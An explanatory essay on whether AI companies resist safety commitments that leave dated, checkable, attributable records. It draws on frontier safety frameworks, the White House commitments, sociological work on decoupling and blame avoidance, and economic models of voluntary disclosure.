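# Why AI developers may resist safety measures that create legible track records

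## What a legible track record is, and the claim about AI developers

Companies that develop advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make many public statements about safety. They promise to test their models, to hold back a model they cannot make safe, and to let outsiders examine their work. Their leaders also predict how fast the technology will advance and how dangerous it will become. Some of these statements leave a legible track record, but many do not. A legible track record is a lasting record of dated, specific claims or promises that an outsider can trace to a decision-maker and check against what happened.

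Some critics think AI developers deliberately avoid, weaken or drop safety measures that would leave a legible track record, because the record would expose errors made by the people in charge. The claim is hard to test because a company can have several other reasons, some of them good, for resisting the same measures.

### Five tests

A statement adds to a legible track record if it passes five tests:

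- **Dated.** It carries the day its author made it and, for a promise or a forecast, the day it falls due.
- **Specific.** It is narrow enough that some outcomes would contradict it.
- **Checkable.** Someone outside the company can get hold of the evidence that would settle the matter.
- **Attributable.** A reader can tell which person or small body made the decision.
- **Public and lasting.** Outsiders can read it now, and will still be able to find the original wording years later.

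Larkmoor AI is an invented developer. In its annual letter, it promises "the highest standards of safety" and the involvement of outside experts "as appropriate". On 1 March 2027, its chief executive signs a notice on its website saying that Larkmoor will publish, by 30 June, a named laboratory's full report on whether Larkmoor's current model helps novices make biological weapons. The same day, the chief scientist records in an internal log an 80 per cent chance that no government will order a Larkmoor model off the market before the end of the year. In July, an outside nonprofit gives the company a C for safety.

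| Statement | Dated | Specific | Checkable | Attributable | Public and lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague pledge | No deadline | No | No | No | Yes |
| Dated commitment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the notice stays up |
| Logged forecast | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not until Larkmoor publishes the log |
| Outside grade | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |

An outsider needs a run of forecasts, not just one, to assess the chief scientist's judgement. If a government does ban a Larkmoor model, the chief scientist can fairly reply that a forecast of 80 per cent allowed for that. But if the chief scientist logs fifty unrelated events at 80 per cent and about forty happen, the judgement was sound, and if only twenty-five happen, it was badly overconfident. The nonprofit, by contrast, assigns its grade from outside the company. A reader can recalculate the grade if the nonprofit publishes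 its criteria and evidence, but a C for the whole company does not show who at Larkmoor decided what.

A promise can pass all five tests without being a good one. Larkmoor could hire a weak laboratory and still do everything it promised.

A case from late 2026 illustrates the first test. At the end of September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It had no enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It also had no deadlines, so no company could be late. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the signatories added some in December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December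 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. Each will only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by that second date, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Still, a journalist can ask on 1 January 2027 whether a given company met the deadline for hiring an auditor.

### What companies have promised

The first large set of promises dates from July 2023, when seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covers the following undertakings:

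1. to have insiders and outsiders attack the models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming");
2. to share information about risks with governments and other companies;
3. to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
4. to reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images;
6. to publish a report on the abilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model;
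7. to prioritise research on risks to society;
8. to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues.

Only the sixth commitment comes close to passing the tests, since a model release is public and either comes with a report or doesn't. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that the text gave no decidable criteria for having kept a commitment, and that nobody had set up a way to monitor them. They wrote their own criteria, thirty yes-or-no questions based on the wording, and two of them separately answered every question for all sixteen companies. They agreed on 363 of 480 answers,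 or about 76 per cent, where random answers would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the commitments themselves, plausibly, since the seventh includes a general promise of "empowering trust and safety teams".

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen organisations accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are much more specific. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy held in a database of AI policy documents, each signatory would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable unless the developer reduces them, and state what the developer will do on reaching one. In the extreme case, signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They could change their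 approach, but had to explain the change publicly. They could also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, but they were still to share more with trusted parties such as their home governments. A closing note adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

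One part of the Seoul text called for a visible product by a deadline, so outsiders can check it by counting the published frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), a survey by the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve. Ten came from the sixteen original signatories. The other six (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) are not on the list.

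### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Its core rules take the form "if a model can do this, we will do that". The "if" is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. The developer tests whether a model has crossed the threshold and, if it has, adds safeguards before release. Some thresholds also require safeguards during training.

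A pause commitment applies when safeguards are not ready. Microsoft wrote that it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, wrote that it would stop developing a model's capabilities if it could not secure the model to the required level. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Anthropic has since removed its pause commitment.

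Pausing is different from promising to pause. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That was an action, and perhaps a costly one, but outsiders can identify a missed pause only if the developer wrote down beforehand the conditions that would require one.

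The frameworks' results on the five tests vary, sometimes within one document. xAI's framework accepts a model for release if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. That threshold is specific, but the questions are internal to xAI, so outsiders cannot run the test. xAI's honesty criterion uses MASK, a published benchmark that outsiders can run, but it only requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2, so a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would pass.

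Few of the frameworks include such numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the same twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks often defined thresholds with words like "severe" or "acceptable" and no measurable condition. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including a pause, and often left unclear who had the final say. OpenAI's framework is clearer on that last point, giving the chief executive or someone they designate the final decision on release, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

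### The claim, and an older argument that resembles it

The claim is that, of two safety measures with similar burdens and benefits, developers will more strongly resist the one that leaves a legible track record, and that they do so because the record would make their leaders' errors visible. If a company drops a checkable promise but keeps vaguer ones that were about as burdensome, that gives some support to the claim about what developers resist. It doesn't support the claim about their motive without further evidence.

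Two critics of company self-governance made a related argument in 2024, when only a few frameworks existed. Frontier AI requires enormous spending on computing power, and the investors and technology companies that fund it expect a return and can move their money to a rival. A developer that gives up profit for safety therefore falls behind, so the companies still at the frontier are those that act as profit-maximisers, whatever their founders wanted. A framework binds a company only as long as its leaders choose, so they will discard it once it becomes inconvenient. The critics thought public pressure would not prevent this, and pointed to Meta, which then had no framework and had suffered no visible consequences. Meta has since published one, which weakens the example a little but does not refute the argument, because the critics also said that a profit-maximiser has reason to publish a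 framework to ward off regulation.

The economic argument is about the company's money, and it holds even if no leader has made a mistake or fears exposure. The narrower claim is about the reputation of particular people, so the two can lead us to expect different reactions to the same measure. A forecast log costs almost nothing to keep and might even improve the company's planning. A developer should have no great objection to it on the economic argument, but its leaders should dislike it very much if the narrower claim is right. A quiet three-month delay to a profitable product, with no reason given, is expensive and leaves almost nothing to check, so the economic argument gives a developer a strong reason to object and the narrower claim gives its leaders little.

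Much of the evidence that people cite for either view is what we would expect if either were true. For example, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026), an item from the American public-radio programme Here & Now, reported on an outside review which found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

### Five explanations of resistance

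**Blame avoidance**, the motive in the claim itself, means that leaders arrange decisions, records or responsibilities so that nobody can blame them for a failure. If this motive dominates, we would expect developers to resist revealing measures as strongly when they are cheap as when they are expensive. We would also expect them to drop deadlines while keeping the aims attached to them, and to replace named people with committees. Unlike the other explanations, blame avoidance also predicts that resistance will ease when a new chief executive arrives, because that person has little to fear from a predecessor's forecasts.

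If **competitive cost** is the motive, companies will drop whatever slows them down, whether or not it is legible, and keep whatever doesn't. A company can act on this motive honestly by making some commitments conditional. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments*, a post from a site that tracked developers' safety practices, proposed that when a step is costly and ineffective for one company alone, the company should promise to take it if all its frontier rivals do, and explain what assurance it would accept. Stelling and colleagues observed that several frameworks already measure risk relative to competitors. Whether such a clause is an honest condition or a way to avoid the commitment depends on how precisely the company has defined the trigger.

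The third explanation, **legal exposure**, has grown stronger since 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues noted that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fine is small for companies of this size, but a precise promise can also help a plaintiff, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. If this explanation is right, companies should switch from "will" to "may" around the time a law or lawsuit gives the word consequences, even if their internal practice stays the same.

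**Secrecy or security** is sometimes a sufficient reason not to publish. A company that described in full how it guards its model weights would help thieves. But this reason applies only to certain subjects, and it justifies withholding details from the public, not from a government or an auditor bound to confidentiality. It also doesn't easily justify saying nothing, since Wang and colleagues found that for each of their questions about weight security, at least one company had published enough to earn a yes.

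Finally, the measure may have **real faults**. Some White House commitments did not suit every signatory. Wang and colleagues give the example of protecting model weights, which had little relevance to signatories that largely do not develop models. Thresholds can also be wrong, since developers write them before anyone has seen the abilities in question. A company that objects because of such faults should be able to name them, and experts with no stake in the company should tend to agree. Its revisions should also make some rules stricter and others looser.

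The most useful difference between the explanations is what they predict will happen after a company drops a commitment. Suppose Larkmoor promised to pause training under stated conditions, then withdrew the promise.

| Main motive | What Larkmoor puts in its place | What would bring the promise back |
|---|---|---|
| Blame avoidance | Aims with no date, condition or named person | Little, while the same leaders remain |
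| Competitive cost | An equally checkable promise that depends on rivals' conduct | Matching promises from rivals |
| Legal exposure | Much the same practice under looser wording | Legal protection for companies that report candidly |
| Secrecy or security | The same promise, with the evidence going to an auditor in confidence | An outsider whom the company trusts with access |
| Real faults | A different promise, as checkable as the old one, with the fault explained | Nothing, if the new promise works better |

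If a company replaces a commitment with one that is equally easy to check, that counts heavily against blame avoidance, because a leader afraid of being judged would be unlikely to make another checkable promise. A vague replacement is weaker evidence of blame avoidance than it seems, because cautious lawyers and frightened executives both produce vague wording. A company worried about cost may also not bother to write a conditional promise if it thinks its rivals will never agree. Outsiders also need to see what changed and why. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and warned that without a log of changes and reasons, observers cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a retreat.

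## Sociological theory of why organisations avoid being checked

Sociologists have spent about fifty years trying to explain why organisations such as schools, hospitals and chemical companies avoid inspection. Their explanations differ on whether avoidance requires anyone in the organisation to fear blame, a difference that matters a great deal for AI developers.

### Policies adopted for legitimacy

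In the most influential of these accounts, *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) proposed that many formal structures serve to make an organisation look legitimate. Theorists had assumed that organisations have departments, procedures and written policies to coordinate work, but researchers who watched organisations closely kept finding that people broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented. People share ideas of what a responsible organisation has, such as a personnel department and a safety programme. An organisation that adopts these things gains legitimacy, which brings funding and some protection from charges of negligence. One of Meyer and Rowan's examples is an economic analysis that perhaps nobody at a company reads or believes. When a plan fails, managers can still point to the analysis as proof that they were prudent.

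Comparing an organisation's formal structure with its work exposes problems, because general rules fit particular cases badly and rules from different sources contradict each other. A factory with a simple product can inspect the work and correct it. But in an organisation that depends on its legitimacy, Meyer and Rowan wrote, closely aligning structure and work "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". Such an organisation therefore lets its policies and practice diverge, which they called decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals, keep the goals vague and lose track of results. Hospitals, in their example, aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information about cure rates.

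These organisations depend on an assumption of good faith. People inside them act as though their colleagues are competent, and outsiders such as trustees and accrediting agencies mostly do the same. An inspection openly breaks that assumption, so it can damage morale before it has found anything. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected these organisations to minimise evaluation by both their own managers and outsiders.

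That comes close to the claim about AI developers, but the motive is different, because the record threatens the standing of the whole organisation, whoever is in charge. Meyer and Rowan called the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent", and thought it might get better work out of people than close control would.

Meyer and Rowan's theory applies to some organisations more than others. Customers can inspect a car, so car makers have less room for decoupling. Research and development units have more, because their methods are uncertain and their output is hard to appraise. An AI developer seems to belong in both groups. A customer can quickly find out whether a model writes working code, but nobody can easily tell whether a safety team has lowered the chance of a catastrophe. If Meyer and Rowan are right, we should expect AI developers to measure closely what their models can do and evaluate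 safety work much more loosely, regardless of who the chief executive is.

They argued from examples, many of them about schools, and left most of the testing to others. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Explaining institutional decoupling*, studied a case where outsiders could compare what companies announced with what they did. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American companies were under pressure to show that someone was controlling their executives. Many announced programmes to buy back their own shares, but some never bought any. Over the six years of the study, companies were more likely not to carry out an announced programme when their top executives had more power over the board. This suggests that leaders' interests are part of the explanation, though an executive might skip a buyback simply to keep the cash.

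Governments may also want less than they ask for. *Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game* argues, contrary to the usual assumption, that policymakers sometimes promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only as a ceremony. The White House commitments of 2023, which had no criteria for compliance and no monitor, would fit that description, but a government that was in a hurry and had no law to enforce could have produced the same commitments.

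Decoupling can also occur when an organisation follows its policies fully. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that the familiar gap between policy and practice had drawn attention away from a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends. Under growing pressure to be accountable, organisations increasingly do what their policies require, but those activities often have no clear link to the goal. Suppose Larkmoor promises to have experts attack each new model for 200 hours before release. Stopping after 50 hours would separate policy from practice. Larkmoor could also complete all 200 hours without knowing whether that would uncover a dangerous ability, which would separate means from ends.

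A legible track record would expose Larkmoor in the first case, but in the second it would make the company look better than it is. Bromley and Powell expected organisations in the second position to become more complicated internally, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main goals. So a developer that revises its framework every few months may be doing so because it doesn't know what works, rather than to escape its old promises.

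### Managers who outrun their mistakes

In the early 1980s, the American sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed and observed managers at a chemical company, a textile company and a public relations firm to learn what moral rules they followed in practice. His book *Moral mazes* (1988) describes companies in which superiors set objectives and leave the details to subordinates. Credit for successes goes to the superiors. Leaving the details with subordinates also spares superiors what Jackall called "guilty knowledge".

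The managers Jackall studied changed jobs often, and their bosses judged them on short-term results. A plant manager's bonus might depend on return on assets, which is profit divided by the value of the plant and its stock. The quickest way to raise that figure is to put off maintenance and run down supplies, which managers called "milking" a plant. The plant looks excellent for a couple of years, and the manager wins promotion. Then the machines start to fail, and the successor, who has to spend heavily on repairs, looks wasteful by comparison.

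Managers can outrun their mistakes because nobody connects the damage to the earlier decision. "There is no tracking system for credit or blame in the big corporation," Jackall told Laroche (2006) in an interview for a management journal. A company lawyer had told him that if a badly drafted contract clause caused harm years later, whoever then held the job would have to deal with it, and nobody would trace it to the person who wrote it. In *Moral Mazes Redux* (2009), Jackall added that people who outrun their mistakes may end up with the authority to blame others for them. When a failure was too recent to outrun, managers could still dispute who was responsible. After a new chemical process lost about $50 million, Jackall found the research staff blaming the engineers for poor execution and the engineers blaming the researchers for a poor idea.

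A forecast log or a signed commitment would supply some of the tracking that these companies lacked, so ambitious managers would have good reason to dislike both. But Jackall mostly documented that tracking was missing, and managers can benefit from that without anyone having arranged it. A company may have no log of its leaders' predictions because the leaders blocked one or because nobody thought to keep one.

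Jackall's account fits the top of an AI company imperfectly. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since its founding in 2021, so no successor has inherited his early forecasts. Jackall noticed that executives at the top, with nowhere left to move, tend to brazen out their mistakes. A founder who expects to stay might fear a lasting record more than a manager who expects to leave would, and would have more power to prevent it. Another founder might welcome the record because they would keep the credit for good calls.

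Jackall's sample had limits too. He gathered some material at 36 other companies that refused him full access. Executives urged him to take the word "ethics" out of his proposal and write about decision-making instead. The companies that let him in may have been unusually relaxed about being studied, or may have had someone willing to vouch for him. He also said in 2006 that he had done no extensive fieldwork in newly decentralised organisations, but he suspected from talking to people who worked in them that personal ties mattered even more there.

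### Preparing for blame before it comes

Political scientists have studied fear of blame more directly. Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2011), sorted the ways in which officeholders protect themselves into three groups:

- **Presentation** covers excuses, spin, changing the subject and keeping quiet.
- **Agency** means distributing formal responsibility so that blame lands elsewhere, for example by delegating a decision to a contractor or spreading it across a committee.
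- **Policy** means choosing what the organisation does, and how, so as to leave little to criticise. Officials can follow a fixed procedure even where judgement would do better, or give up a risky service altogether.

Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish between avoiding blame in anticipation of trouble and avoiding it in response. The first matters more for legible track records, because a leader usually decides whether to sign a dated promise or log a forecast before anyone knows the outcome.

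Years before his book, Hood had tested related ideas about how organisations respond to demands for openness. *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) compared how British authorities handled six risks: radon gas in homes, benzene from car exhausts, sex offenders released from prison, dangerous dogs, road traffic, and pesticide residues in food and water. Pressure for openness had grown substantially in only three of them (benzene, sex offenders and pesticides). Hood and Rothstein then asked whether the responsible organisations simply complied, bent each demand to suit their own purposes, or retreated in stages.

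They found some of each. In 1999, the government agreed to name the retailers and suppliers of food that it tested for pesticides. But it reported only once a year and warned suppliers at least eight weeks ahead, so a supplier caught by the tests could reply that it had solved the problem long ago. For benzene, the government set a target in 1997 that would take effect only in 2004, when cleaner engines and fuels would probably have reduced benzene enough to meet it with little other effort.

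The handling of sex offenders is harder to judge. After a 1997 law required the police to keep a register, the police, probation officers and social services began to assess offenders jointly, using written checklists. The agencies shared more information as a result. But if an offender reoffended, no single agency would take the blame, and each could show that it had followed the procedure. Many of the officials Hood and Rothstein interviewed acknowledged this protection from blame. Because the checklists also improved the work, we can infer little from their existence about why the agencies adopted them.

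Hood and Rothstein concluded that a wish to limit "blame and liability" fitted the overall pattern best. That phrase combines two motives, avoiding blame and avoiding liability, which we would like to separate for the claim about AI developers. Food and farming companies in competitive markets wanted regulators to be more open about how they set standards, but opposed openness about enforcement, citing commercial confidentiality. Hood and Rothstein read this as avoiding blame, but a company that only wanted to avoid losing customers to a rival would have done the same.

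*Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, a later study by Hood, Jennings and colleagues, tracked how ministers and officials responded to failures in school-leaving exams in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002, and estimated how each response affected the next day's level of blame. The sequence of responses was broadly in line with theories of blame avoidance, but didn't precisely match the study's hypothesis. These studies are also all of government, where ministers face an opposition party whose job is to assign blame, and a company's chief executive has no close equivalent.

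### Choosing not to know

Someone who fears blame is safest if no record is ever made. Strategic ignorance means choosing not to learn or record something because knowing it would create a duty or a liability. Experimenters have produced it in the laboratory, but sociologists have mostly looked for it in public disputes.

McGoey (2012), in *The logic of strategic ignorance*, argued that ignorance can be an asset because it helps people deny liability after a disaster and can help experts defend their authority when events are unpredictable. McGoey's main case was Ketek, an antibiotic licensed by American regulators and later linked by doctors to liver failure. Physicians, regulators and the manufacturer, Sanofi-Aventis, all had reasons to show how little they had known about the risks. McGoey's earlier paper, *On the will to ignorance in bureaucracy* (2007), used interviews with British psychiatrists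 and health analysts to examine a similar avoidance of knowledge about the safety of antidepressants such as Prozac.

Strategic ignorance is hard to tell from ordinary ignorance. British authorities had little or no data on benzene in the air until the 1990s, about twenty years after scientists had identified it as a cause of cancer. Few people had asked for the data, and monitoring costs money, so this may have been ordinary ignorance, though it looks suspicious in hindsight. To call it strategic, we would need evidence that someone saw a chance to find out and turned it down because of what the answer might require them to do.

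Even a clear decision to stop investigating can have several motives. McGoey told New Humanist that strategic ignorance is more than a quirk of individual psychology, because powerful groups can make it look legitimate. The example was Tony Blair's pressure, as British prime minister, to end a bribery investigation into the arms company BAE Systems. McGoey attributed this to fear of embarrassment, while the government cited national security. AI developers can also cite national security when they withhold the results of dangerous-capability tests, but it is a weaker reason for not running the tests.

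### What happens when inspectors get in

An organisation may be able to let inspectors in and still avoid having its work checked. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits come to focus on whatever auditors can check. Auditors can seldom examine all the work itself, and may lack the expertise to judge it, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling the work, such as whether a procedure exists and whether the right person signed the form. Managers then build systems that leave a trail of such forms. The public is reassured when the auditor reports that everything is in order, even though nobody has established that the work was good.

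Power's worry would apply to the auditors AI companies agreed to hire under the 2026 White House accord if those auditors mainly check internal controls. They could confirm that a company has a procedure for testing models on biology and that a senior manager approved the results, without learning whether the test would catch a dangerous model. Checking the controls still has some value, because a company with no procedure probably isn't testing carefully. But leaders who wanted reassurance without exposure would happily accept such an audit, so a developer's willingness to accept one is weak evidence that it isn't trying to avoid blame.

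Outside grades are harder for leaders to steer, and they can do a different kind of damage by encouraging gaming, which raises a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed administrators and professors at American law schools about the magazine U.S. News & World Report's annual ranking. Schools shifted scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores. Some moved applicants with lower scores into part-time programmes, whose students the magazine didn't count, or gave unemployed graduates temporary jobs so they could report them as employed. Schools also sent expensive brochures to colleagues elsewhere who filled in the magazine's reputation survey.

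The ranking also helped to create the differences it reported. A small fall in rank, perhaps from a trivial change in the data, could put off strong applicants, and the weaker intake would then lower the school's rank again the following year. Many deans detested the ranking, and a dean could have good reason to do so without having any mistakes to hide. An AI company that complains about an outside scorecard may have an equally good case.

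### Hollow promises that later bind, and good reasons to resist

Decoupling isn't always permanent, so a safety policy adopted for show may still have some value. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes two years of fieldwork at an American city primary school that had long professed accountability while its teachers ran their classrooms as they pleased. A new principal then started to enforce accountability. Hallett called this recoupling, meaning that practice comes back into line with a policy people had treated as ceremony. In the turmoil that followed, teachers lost their certainty about how to do their jobs and fought the principal over the change.

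Hood and Rothstein's study gives the example of a 1980 European directive that limited each pesticide in drinking water to 0.1 parts per billion, which was effectively zero. British officials at first assumed that suppliers were meeting the limit. When research showed many breaches, ministers campaigned for looser limits and told suppliers that they could exceed the European limit if the water met health-based limits. In 1989, the government privatised the suppliers in England and Wales and required them to monitor and disclose residues. The industry spent about £2 billion on compliance over the following decade or so. The 1980 limit could constrain suppliers because it was specific enough for anyone with a measurement to see a breach.

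Blame avoidance might explain the change, since the new companies had no past denials to defend and ministers no longer ran the water supply. Cost explains it at least as well, because the companies could charge the whole expense to customers who had no other supplier. The law had also changed at the same time, so we can't tell from this case which of the three mattered most.

California's Senate Bill 53 may likewise make voluntary safety frameworks binding. However, a company can keep its voluntary promises separate from its legal ones, as Anthropic does with a separate document for legal compliance.

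Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen defended promises that run ahead of practice more generally in *CSR as aspirational talk* (2013), an article about corporate social responsibility. They argued that when managers announce an ideal, employees and critics can hold them to it, and the embarrassment of falling short can lead them to improve. If outsiders punish every gap between talk and action, companies will learn to promise only what they already do. This is a reasonable warning to anyone who grades AI developers on broken commitments. But managers are only embarrassed if someone can show that they have fallen short, and a company can treat a promise with no date as an aspiration for as long as it likes. The argument therefore supports ambitious promises but not vague ones.

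Resistance can also protect sound judgement. Petrochemical companies wanted more openness about how a British panel of scientists had arrived at its benzene standard. The department in charge worried that full openness would make the advisers less candid, and proposed to publish minutes that were not verbatim or left out who had said what. This would hide individual errors, but it might also produce better advice, because scientists could think aloud and change their minds without being reported in the press. The British authorities also had a serious reason to keep the sex offenders register confidential, since publishing names might provoke vigilantes and drive offenders into hiding, away from the officials supervising them.

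An AI company could make the same argument about a forecast log. If staff know that the public will read every estimate, they may record the number that looks respectable instead of the one they believe. Publishing the log after a few years, or showing it in confidence to an outside body, would answer much of that objection and still let outsiders check the forecasts.

### What fieldwork can show about motive

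All of these mechanisms can produce the same visible result, a policy that outsiders can't compare with practice. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. It found that companies facing identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some did it deliberately, where managers knew much more than outsiders and saw an advantage in the gap. Others drifted into it because outsiders wanted incompatible things and the managers themselves disagreed about what to do. A reader could not have distinguished the two groups by their published policies alone.

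Interviews have their own weakness, since people who hide things from regulators may also hide them from sociologists, or from themselves. Jackall partly got round this by staying long enough to compare what managers said in public with what they said in private, and by studying 18 whistleblowers in 13 organisations. Still, his findings are only about the people and organisations he studied. They make it reasonable to suspect that executives at an AI company would rather not be traceable, and to take precautions, but they are not evidence that any particular executive is trying to avoid being traced.

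To show that the leaders of OpenAI or Anthropic acted to avoid blame, a researcher would need drafts from which a name or deadline was later removed, minutes that give the reason for the decision, or testimony from people who were present. Without those, the best evidence is a comparison of cases where blame avoidance and rival explanations predict different behaviour.

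## Models and experiments on disclosure, reputation and chosen ignorance

An economist can model a company with only one motive and work out what it would do. An experimenter can change one feature of a situation and keep the rest the same. Fieldworkers can do neither, because they usually find fear of blame, cost and legal caution mixed together. However, the companies in the models are very simple, and the people in the experiments are mostly students.

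### Why nobody should be able to stay silent

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published an argument that implies companies can't hide much. Suppose every AI developer has a safety score between 0 and 1, all equally likely. Each developer knows its own score, can prove it at no cost, and wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible. It can stay silent but can't lie. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* calls this kind of evidence "hard information", the sort an auditor might certify.

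If every developer kept quiet, outsiders would assume the average score, 0.5, for all of them. Every developer with a score above 0.5 would then gain by publishing. Outsiders would conclude that the silent developers had scores between 0 and 0.5, and would assume 0.25. Everyone above 0.25 would then have a reason to publish, which would bring the assumed score down to 0.125. This process, which economists call unraveling, would continue until only the developer with the worst possible score had nothing to gain by publishing.

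If AI developers behaved like this, they would publish their safety records without a law requiring it, and people would treat a company that ignored a safety survey as if it had received the lowest grade.

### How doubt about the evidence protects silence

Managers withhold information even when it would be of no use to a competitor. For example, they withhold forecasts of annual earnings, which would move the share price without changing what the company goes on to earn. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that they do so because outsiders often can't tell whether managers have the information. Investors therefore can't be sure whether a silent company is hiding something or has nothing to disclose.

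To see how much hiding this allows, suppose that each developer has evidence of its score with probability q. Outsiders know q, but not which developers have evidence. A developer with evidence publishes if its score is above some threshold t. The silent developers are then a mixture of two groups:

- those without evidence, a share 1 − q of all developers, with an average score of 1/2;
- those hiding a score below t, a share qt of all developers, with an average score of t/2.

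Outsiders give a silent developer the average score of this mixture. A developer whose score is exactly t must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so t has to equal that average:

t = [(1 − q)/2 + q t²/2] / [(1 − q) + q t]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

q t²/2 + (1 − q)t − (1 − q)/2 = 0,

and the positive solution simplifies to t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Chance that a developer has evidence (q) | Score below which it hides the evidence (t) | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding something |
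|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When q is 0.5, a developer with proof that its score is only 0.1 can stay silent, and outsiders will treat it as if it scored 0.41. This hurts developers that have no evidence, because their average score is 0.5 but outsiders treat them as 0.41 too. As q approaches 1, a lack of evidence becomes a less plausible explanation for silence, and unraveling returns. Outsiders could therefore get more results published by finding out which tests each developer has run, without forcing anyone to publish.

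Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considered what happens when investors learn bad news about a silent company from another source. Investors lower their estimate of the company, and if it falls below the score the company has been hiding, managers gain by publishing that score to show that things aren't as bad as investors fear. But doing so reveals that they had been withholding it. For example, if an outside laboratory reported that Larkmoor's model helps people make weapons, and Larkmoor replied the next morning with a milder test result from five months earlier, we would learn that it had withheld that result for five months.

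Developers may also stay silent because publishing is costly. Robert Verrecchia, whose survey *Essays on Disclosure* (2001) covers this literature, showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure stops the unraveling partway. With the same scores between 0 and 1, and with every developer holding evidence, a cost of 0.2 would keep every developer below 0.4 silent. (A developer at the threshold t gets t − 0.2 by publishing and t/2 by staying silent, and these are equal at 0.4.) That is almost the same threshold as when only half the developers have evidence and publishing is free. So if we never see a published score below about 0.4, the reason might be that rivals would exploit the details, or that outsiders can't tell weak companies from those with no evidence. Showing the result to an auditor in confidence would remove much of the first reason but wouldn't affect the second.

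### When it pays not to measure

So far, luck has decided who has evidence, but a developer can choose whether to run a test and whether to let anyone know about it. Suppose outsiders believe that half of all developers have evidence, and Larkmoor doesn't yet know its own score. If it tests openly, outsiders will expect the result and it will have to publish, so their estimate of its score will average 0.5. If it can prove that it hasn't tested, they will also estimate 0.5. If it tests in secret, it can publish any score above 0.41 and otherwise pass for a developer without evidence, which raises the average estimate to 0.59. A company that cares only about its image should therefore test privately and keep outsiders unsure whether it tests.

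Not testing becomes attractive when a developer would lose more from a bad result than it would gain from a good one. Suppose a government department buys only from developers whose expected score is at least 0.4. If the department knows Larkmoor hasn't tested, Larkmoor's expected score is 0.5 and it keeps the contract. If Larkmoor tests openly, it has a 40 per cent chance of losing the contract and gains nothing from a high score. A capability threshold can have a similar effect, because crossing it brings extra costs, with no reward for staying below it.

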